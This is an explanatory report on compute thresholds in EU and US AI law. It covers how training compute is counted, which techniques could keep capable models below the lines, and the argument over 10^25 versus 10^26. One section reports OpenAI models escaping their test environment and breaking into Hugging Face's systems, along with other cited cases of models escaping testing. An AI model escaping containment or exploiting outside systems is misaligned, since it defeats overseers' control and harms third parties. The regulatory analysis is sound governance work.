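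Regulators prefer training compute to better proxies for practical reasons. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they can estimate a model's compute before training begins, whereas safety tests can't be run until there is a model to test. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies.

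Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker and therefore safer model. This holds only if the design and training method stay the same, and developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with the same compute.

### The arithmetic

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common estimate for language models:

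training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations, which the same model would cross at about 23.8 trillion training tokens. To cross California's cutoff of 10^26, it would need about 238 trillion tokens, or ten times as many parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

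The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them. If a model has 700 billion parameters but uses 70 billion for each token, entering 700 billion gives 6.3 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's cutoff. Training it actually takes about a tenth as many, which is below the cutoff.

A developer can also work from its records of chip use:

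training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 29 days, and reaching 10^26 would take 293. If the developer assumed 50% utilisation instead, its compute estimate for the same chip time would be 25% higher.

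The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The true total behind an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The developer must document its assumptions and the uncertainty in them.

Unlike TPP, the export measure for chips, the EU's total counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers involved.

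### The EU's two lines

The 10^25 cutoff is in the EU AI Act itself. The Commission's guidelines add a lower cutoff of 10^23 to help developers judge whether their model is general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to them.

A model trained with more than 10^23 operations probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The cutoff is only indicative: a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

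The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 operations as typical for a model with a billion parameters, after examining eight models of roughly that size. One with 3.8 billion parameters had used 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold. Another had only 600 million parameters but exceeded the threshold, using 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because it had trained on eleven times as much text.

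A provider that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations takes on the extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk. Crossing this line adds more duties for developers of open models than for others, because they also lose two exemptions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that release a model free of charge under a genuinely open licence need not keep documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, unless it poses systemic risk.

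A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, so the notification can be due before training ends. A developer that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP has to keep tracking its compute, because later fine-tuning could push the model over the threshold.

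To rebut the presumption, a developer can use actual or forecast test scores to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made a dangerous model safe. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it.

A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so rebuttal should become easier over time for models just over the threshold. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would make the largest training runs ten times larger in about 20 months. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP may once have been near the frontier, but a developer training one now could plausibly show that it is far behind. The European Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold.

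The EU has not changed the 10^25 figure. It amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to this cutoff among the amendments, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still lists it as in force in September. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

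### American laws

The 10^26 figure entered American policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies training models above that threshold had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the models' weights (the learned parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have since adopted the same number.

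California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review. Its compute total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The statutory definitions, as the California Department of Technology reproduces them, cover a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day.

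A company with annual revenue of $500 million or less takes on fairly light duties when it crosses the compute threshold. Its transparency report for a new model must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A company above the revenue threshold must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

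The revenue test counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A start-up under the same ownership as a large company may therefore face the heavier duties immediately, while an independent start-up whose revenue passes $500 million this year would not face them until January.

*SB 53* (2025), a September bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the increase in the revenue cutoff from an earlier draft's $100 million among several concessions to opponents. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had the heavier duties under the draft but has only the lighter ones under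 the final law.

Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that some observers worry about a "regulatory cliff" at the thresholds. Crossing 10^26 adds far more requirements for a company with $2 billion in revenue than for one with $50 million, so the richer company has more reason to keep a model just below that threshold, though it can also better afford to comply.

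New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two cutoffs as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, including California's, but not in New York's. The Illinois law, S.B. 315, also follows California's approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

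California may come to rely less on its compute threshold. In November 2026, the state recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and the 10^26 cutoff still applies.

### What belongs in the total

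Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the large initial run. They argued that scaling laws describe that run alone, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that companies fine-tune a model too often to keep remeasuring it. They also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. If so, counting the operations in fine-tuning misses most of the effect of those improvements.

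Developers now spend much more compute on reinforcement learning than they once did, so leaving it out of the count could omit a substantial part of a model's training. The EU and California both count it toward their thresholds.

Under the EU guidelines, a developer must count the operations used to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), including data it discards. It doesn't have to count the operations used to generate publicly available synthetic data, which can be impossible to tell apart from other public text. In distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", the developer can also leave out the operations used to train the teacher.

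Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens. The developer keeps the best 1 trillion, adds 14 trillion tokens of ordinary text and trains a student with 70 billion parameters on the result. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because the model makes a prediction but does not adjust itself. The developer could arrive at any of four totals:

| What the developer counts | Total |
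|---|---|
| The student's training only | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus writing the 1 trillion tokens it kept | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| The above, plus writing the 9 trillion tokens it discarded | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| The above, plus the teacher's own training on 15 trillion tokens | 5.0 × 10^25 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest for the same student model. Under the EU guidelines, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 if the data stays private, which puts the model over the threshold. Making the data public lowers the total to 6.3 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, although the model is no less capable. California's definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a developer near 10^26 would have less guidance.

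The EU guidelines exclude failed experiments from the compute count if the only benefit was what the researchers learned. If a developer abandons a run after 4 × 10^24 operations, starts again from scratch and finishes after another 8 × 10^24, it reports 8 × 10^24. If it had instead continued from the parameters saved in the first run, it would have to report 1.2 × 10^25. Compute is also added up for merged models, so combining two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations gives 1.2 × 10^25.

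The EU guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that this test applies only to other companies, because any modification by the original developer counts as part of the same model.

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations:

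- If the same company later adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and it must notify the Commission.
- If a second company adds the 2.5 × 10^24, that is 31% of the original, so the test does not make it a provider. The model has had just as much training, but neither company would normally have to notify anyone.
- If the second company adds 3 × 10^24, or 37.5%, it becomes a provider. It must also count the training behind the weights it started from, which brings its total to 1.1 × 10^25.

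The one-third test is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore still treat the company that added 31% as a provider.

If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, and that model is not classed as posing systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^23 instead. In this example, that would lower the threshold from 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of 80. A developer that keeps its compute secret could therefore create extra work for its customers. That work is limited, since the provider of a modified model without systemic risk only has to document the modification and the new data. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

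California's law has a similar gap. Its definition of a frontier developer is based on how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use on the model. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but on a plain reading neither company is a frontier developer.

The EU and the 2023 US order also left out the compute used to run a finished model, as Ansari points out, even though a model can often solve harder problems with more compute per answer.

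### How many models are over each line

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 at about 30, and the number above 10^26 at two. They used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. They then forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Cutoff | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
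|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

For the forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, then divided that compute between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

Counts since then have been lower than the forecast might suggest. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 and about eighteen above 10^25. If the number above 10^26 had grown at a constant rate from two towards the forecast 81, it would have been about six by then. To reach 81 from three, it would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year.

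This is weak evidence against the forecast, because the counts are unreliable. The number of models ever trained above 10^25 FLOP cannot have fallen from 30 to 18, so the two sources must have included different models or accepted different estimates. Many developers don't publish their compute, and databases take months to add new models, so Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of the data for their model.

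Far more models exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, The Stack's article on the Commission's guidelines.

None of these figures is the number of models a law covers. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate a model released only in China, and that companies that modify models could add to the total. California's revenue cutoff leaves only a handful of companies with the heavier duties.

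If the forecast is roughly right, a fixed cutoff will gradually stop distinguishing frontier models from the rest. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving cutoff, which covers any model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this cutoff would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above the fixed cutoffs would rise every year.

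## How capable models end up below compute thresholds

As training runs grow, a fixed compute cutoff covers more models that are no longer at the frontier, but it can also miss frontier models. A developer may get more capability out of each operation, or move computation to a stage that the law does not count. Either can leave a very capable model below 10^26 operations, or even below 10^25.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could keep capable models below compute thresholds: fine-tuning, reuse of an existing model, model expansion, and more computation when the model is used. The paper was written before California passed SB 53, so it tests the techniques against the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

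Suppose a developer wants a model as capable as one that would take 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch. The table applies their estimates to that model:

| Route | Estimated saving in training compute | Training compute | Below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | None | 1.6 × 10^26 | No |
| Training with 9 × 10^25, then fine-tuning with 7 × 10^25 | None | 1.6 × 10^26 in two stages | Only if the rule ignores the second stage |
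| Distillation from an existing model | 60% to 90% | 1.6 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes, if the rule ignores the teacher |
| Expansion of a smaller model | 20% to 76% | 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 | Depends on the saving |
| Heavier computation at use | About 99% | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |

Fine-tuning doesn't reduce total training compute, so it keeps a capable model below the threshold only if the counting rule leaves some of that compute out. Expanding an existing model or using more compute to run it can keep it below the threshold even if the developer counts every training operation correctly.

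### Fine-tuning, reuse and expansion

Ordinary fine-tuning takes very little compute, but a developer could fine-tune on general text at a much larger scale, which amounts to continuing the original training. The resulting model should be about as capable as one trained in a single run. Biden's order did not say whether this compute counted toward its threshold. The EU and California both count it, so a developer working alone cannot use this method to stay below their thresholds, but two companies that split the training between them may still be able to.

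Pistillo and Villalobos would not count all fine-tuning. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, over 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama, and no regulator could follow every adjustment. They propose counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, which they take to be the least that reliably produces new general abilities. A model's prediction error varies by about 1% through chance, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be 95% confident that it is real. Error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so the extra compute needed is:

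0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

The exemption would give developers a second cutoff to stay under. A company could train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 14%, and report 9.5 × 10^25 for a model that had taken 1.08 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions to their 15% figure, such as a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

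Reuse is harder to deal with because it really does save compute. In distillation, the student model skips much of the work of learning from raw text. In reinforcement learning, kickstarting uses an already trained model to demonstrate a task to a new one, which can go on to outperform it. Reincarnation uses earlier trained models to speed up the training of a new one. One kickstarted model matched a model trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps. Reincarnation cut the compute needed to match an earlier model by a factor of 10 to 15, but the compute needed to surpass it by a factor of only 2 to 5. Reuse therefore saves a developer less when advancing the frontier than when catching up with it.

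Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that all three can reduce compute by up to a factor of ten. This is generous for distillation, because they infer it partly from student models a tenth the size of their teachers, and a smaller model is not always as capable. In a comparison that holds performance constant, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Even that reduction would be enough in the example above.

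A counting rule can catch distillation only by attributing some of the teacher's compute to the student. The EU guidelines go part of the way, by counting the private training data that a teacher writes but not the teacher's own training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two stricter rules:

- The law could cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold. This would miss a student whose teacher took 9 × 10^25 operations.
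- The law could lower the threshold tenfold for any reused model, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. This could bring in many small teams, because distillation is cheap. Six people built Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from OpenAI's models.

They also describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that a developer trains above the threshold, never sells, and uses only to produce a student model below it. In California this would only partly avoid the rules, because training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a transparency report, as National Law Review describes it, applies only when a developer releases a model that is itself above the threshold, so the company could sell the student without one. For the EU, Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act applies to AI systems used only inside a company,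 with narrow exceptions, and adds that the duties remain undeveloped for models in use.

In model expansion, the developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the enlarged version. It learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. In experiments, this saved 20% to 76% of the compute at equal performance. The 76% figure came from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved only 39% on BERT-Base, an early language model. All of these models were tiny by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos caution that researchers did not design most of the experiments to measure compute savings, so the same percentages may not hold at 10^26 operations.

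Adding the compute from the original training and the expansion would catch a developer whose two stages are each below the threshold but exceed it together, but not one whose total is still below it. For that case, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. A regulator would then have to find out how a developer had built a model before knowing which threshold applied.

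### Computation when the model is used

A finished model often does better with more computation for each answer, and this computation does not count as training. The model can reason longer before replying, or attempt a problem many times and submit the best attempt. In one mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, ten times as many attempts improved results as much as five times as much training compute.

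Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computation (running a finished model is called inference). It measures both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of added inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of California's cutoff, and a customer then runs it with ten times the usual computation per answer. That has about the same effect as five times the training computation (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so the model performs roughly like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The customer can do this months after release, without the developer's involvement. In Ord's more extreme example, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might match one trained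 with about 10^27.

The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, and where a person would need a long time to solve the problem. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and coding continue to improve well beyond that point. Ord expected these limits to rise as developers learned to use more inference productively, and noted that OpenAI had already run its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model.

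Heavier inference also uses a lot of compute over time, because the developer trains a model once but runs inference for every answer. By Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, an efficiently trained model that took 10^24 operations to train needs about 10^11 to produce each token. Inference compute rises with the square root of training compute, so a model trained with 10^26 operations needs about 10^12 per token. If the smaller model uses 1,000 times its normal amount to match the larger one, it needs 10^14 per token. The developer saves about 10^26 operations in training but uses about 10^14 extra on every token, which cancels the saving after a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of a thousand tokens each. This approach would suit a popular chatbot poorly, but it would work very well for someone who wants a few thousand excellent answers to hard technical questions, as a person planning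 a cyberattack might.

Ansari found that the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory code attach no duty to inference. The comparison did not include California's SB 53, which has the same gap because it counts only compute used for training and later modifications of the model. The EU does require developers of models above its line to report serious incidents that happen when people use those models, so the gap concerns models below the line that become dangerous through heavy use.

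Counting inference compute toward a threshold would make it partly a rule about how models are used. Ord points out that current thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A developer can calculate a model's training compute before release, but not how much computation a customer will later devote to one problem. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert excess inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. By their estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run at 1,000 times the usual inference would count as 10^26. They concede that this would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding. Hundreds of models have used more than 10^23 operations, and a regulator would have to monitor how people ran all of them. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that recording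 a training run does not.

Ord considers a simpler fix, in which a law could cover models above 10^26 and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. This would keep the duty on the developer, but someone would have to judge whether a model's training fits that description, so part of the bright line would become a standard.

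If a model needs 100 times the usual computation per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks with it. A model that reaches a dangerous level of ability this way therefore can't immediately do as much damage as one that gained the same ability in training, which makes the gap less alarming.

Developers can also use inference during training, by having a model use a lot of computation to solve problems and then training a new model on its best answers. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. Its network played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to choose each one. The developers then trained the network to predict the search's choices and repeated the process. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that does this with private data has to count the computation used to produce the answers, but would not have to count the same computation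 if the answers went to customers.

### Models that fall below the line for other reasons

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could use the four techniques to avoid a rule, but they name none that has. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that the EU threshold gives providers an incentive to "optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them less dangerous. By contrast, Nvidia told reporters and investors that it was designing chips to comply with the export limits, and the chips' specifications support this.

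The same techniques also save money, so developers would use them even if no threshold existed. For example, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the reinforcement learning and other refinement that follows the first large training run, which it applied to a smaller model. When GPT-5 came out, President Trump had already revoked the federal order and California's law was not yet in force, so no American legal duty depended on the 10^26 threshold.

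The most important evidence so far came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, on 4 December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute Claude needs.

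McCandlish made the statement on X and gave no totals for individual models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. This rules out the simplest explanation for the number, that Anthropic left out its reinforcement learning. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10^26 and that several of its Opus models were below it.

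An algorithmic improvement is any change in a model's design, data or training method that gets more ability from the same number of operations. Suppose that reaching a certain level of ability takes 2.7 × 10^26 operations this year, and that better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. A developer could reach the same level with 9 × 10^25 operations next year, which is below California's threshold of 10^26, and with 3 × 10^25 the year after. If the threshold stayed the same, models that reached it would be much more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

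McCandlish's statement is therefore good evidence that the 10^26 line misses some of the models it exists to catch. It is not evidence that Anthropic kept its models below the line on purpose, and several facts count against that:

- A developer avoiding the line would have no reason to stop far short of it, and some of the models were well below.
- Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the line, which would remove any benefit of staying under it.
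- If even one of its models is above 10^26, as "most" suggests, Anthropic is already a frontier developer. Keeping the others below would spare it little beyond a transparency report for each.
- Efficient training saves a great deal of money, with or without a law.

These are inferences from Anthropic's account of itself. Its planning documents could still show that it cut a training run short with the law in mind. Without compute totals for each model, nobody outside the company can tell how many were just under the threshold.

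backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that would rely on checking who has large amounts of compute. One such proposal would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that governments could monitor every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, more clusters are big enough, and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. The figures are guesses, but the reply is sound as far as it goes. Greater efficiency lowers the amount of compute at which monitoring has to start, but monitoring fails only if that amount is common.

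McCandlish expects the problem to grow, because AI systems are doing more of the research that produces better algorithms. Capabilities could then improve faster without larger training runs. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider compute alongside what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed a different measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pre-training loss reflects algorithmic improvements that a count of operations misses, since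 a better method gives a lower loss for the same compute. But it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a loss limit would reward developers for shifting effort into post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 for other reasons.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's frontier model law, SB 53, had been in force for half a year but did not apply. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. "Reporting threshold" could refer to compute or to the severity of the harm, and people have offered three explanations for why the incident fell short.

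According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. This could be right if the models involved took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and the reporting duty depends on the particular model. But a company that has trained any model above the threshold is a frontier developer, so OpenAI would not have been exempt from the law just because the models under test were below it.

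Another possible reason is that the harm was too small. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company would normally fall far short of that, whatever it revealed about the models. If so, a model trained with 10^27 operations could have done the same thing without triggering a report.

The third explanation is that OpenAI had not yet released the models. This would explain a missing transparency report, which is due only when a developer deploys a model. It is a less convincing reason for not reporting the incident, because SB 53 also covers unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

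It is not confirmed which of these reasons the state relied on. The state referred to a reporting threshold, so the reason was more likely too little compute or too little harm than the models' unreleased status. Amending the law to lower the compute cutoff would help only if compute was the reason. If the harm was too small, California would have to redefine which incidents developers must report.

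Coverage under SB 53 would also have achieved less than the headlines suggested. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular safety standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach to the state, normally within 15 days, but the law would not have stopped the test.

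The incident still changed the politics. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, California's governor cited "dozens" of recent cases in which models had escaped testing and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, and recommended independent checks beginning during training.

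Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it in 2024. If compute was the reason SB 53 did not apply, SB 1047 might not have applied either. Pistillo and Villalobos record that its final version also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and added a condition that the training cost more than $100 million. An earlier draft also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Under that wording, an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have counted if it performed well enough, but the developer and the state might have argued about which benchmarks to use.

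### 10^25 or 10^26

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish's disclosure gives the main reason, which is that the higher threshold misses capable models, including Anthropic's own.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover smaller firms. Training costs partly support this objection. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^25 would cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. They also counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model above 10^25 at the end of 2024, but the number of such models is likely to rise steeply.

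How far Sacks's objection applies to Anthropic's proposal depends on how a law defines a large developer. Suppose a company has $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. If California replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in its definition of a frontier model, the company would have to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. If the lower number applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the company would have no new duties. Sacks's objection is strong against the first version. Adding the revenue condition makes it weak, but the law would still miss a small company with a dangerous model.

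Anthropic has a commercial interest in whether the threshold is lowered, though it is not obvious whether it would gain or lose. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so more of its models would be covered. But if Anthropic is already a frontier developer, the extra burden on it would be modest. A high-revenue company whose largest model falls between 10^25 and 10^26 would see the biggest change, going from none of the law's duties to all of them.

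Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours keeping the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for now, because they give the law a clear and narrow scope. It argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so a law should first collect the information lawmakers need to write better laws, though it concedes that the definition of a frontier model could be improved. But a reporting law collects nothing about models below its cutoff. If most new Claude models are below 10^26, the state learns less about them than its lawmakers probably expected.

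Both sides of this dispute accept that compute should decide who is covered. Governor Newsom questioned that when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 figure. Ansari goes further, calling the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", but would still keep thresholds as a first screen. Pistillo and Villalobos reach a similar position because regulators need some way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and compute is an easy, if imperfect, way to do it.

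On the evidence of 2026, 10^25 operations looks like a better first screen than 10^26. Missing frontier models defeats the purpose of the screen, while covering too many models creates paperwork for some companies, which lawmakers can keep light. In the earlier example, the lower threshold would cover the distilled model at 1.6 × 10^25 operations and the expanded model at 3.8 × 10^25, but not the model at 1.6 × 10^24 that relies on heavy inference.

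The improvement would also be temporary. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a cutoff ten times lower would offset only about two years of progress. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure to reflect algorithmic improvements. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year and may recommend new ones, but only the legislature can adopt them.

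## Capability thresholds based on test scores

A threshold based on what a model can do avoids the main weakness of a compute cutoff, which is that a developer can stay under it just by training more efficiently. METR, which introduced the idea of company safety policies in 2023, compared twelve of them in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. But a company has to test a model to learn what the model can do, and the score depends on the test and the tester as well as on the model itself.

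### From a danger to a safeguard

A company that uses a capability threshold describes a danger, chooses a test as a proxy for it, decides which test result should cause concern, and commits to a safeguard if a model reaches that result.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the "High" level of ability if it gives novices enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. That help is measured against what novices could have done with the tools of 2021. Asking novices to make a weapon would be dangerous, so OpenAI needs safer evidence.

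Companies often use written tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory skills, using questions from dozens of expert virologists. In BioLP-bench, researchers insert one mistake into a laboratory procedure and the model has to find it. A high score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model could help a novice. OpenAI promises that if it concludes a model has reached the High level, it won't release the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

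In an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the final step was an if-then rule. Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, the company first had to add stronger safeguards and check that the model didn't need even stronger ones. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated these safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content.

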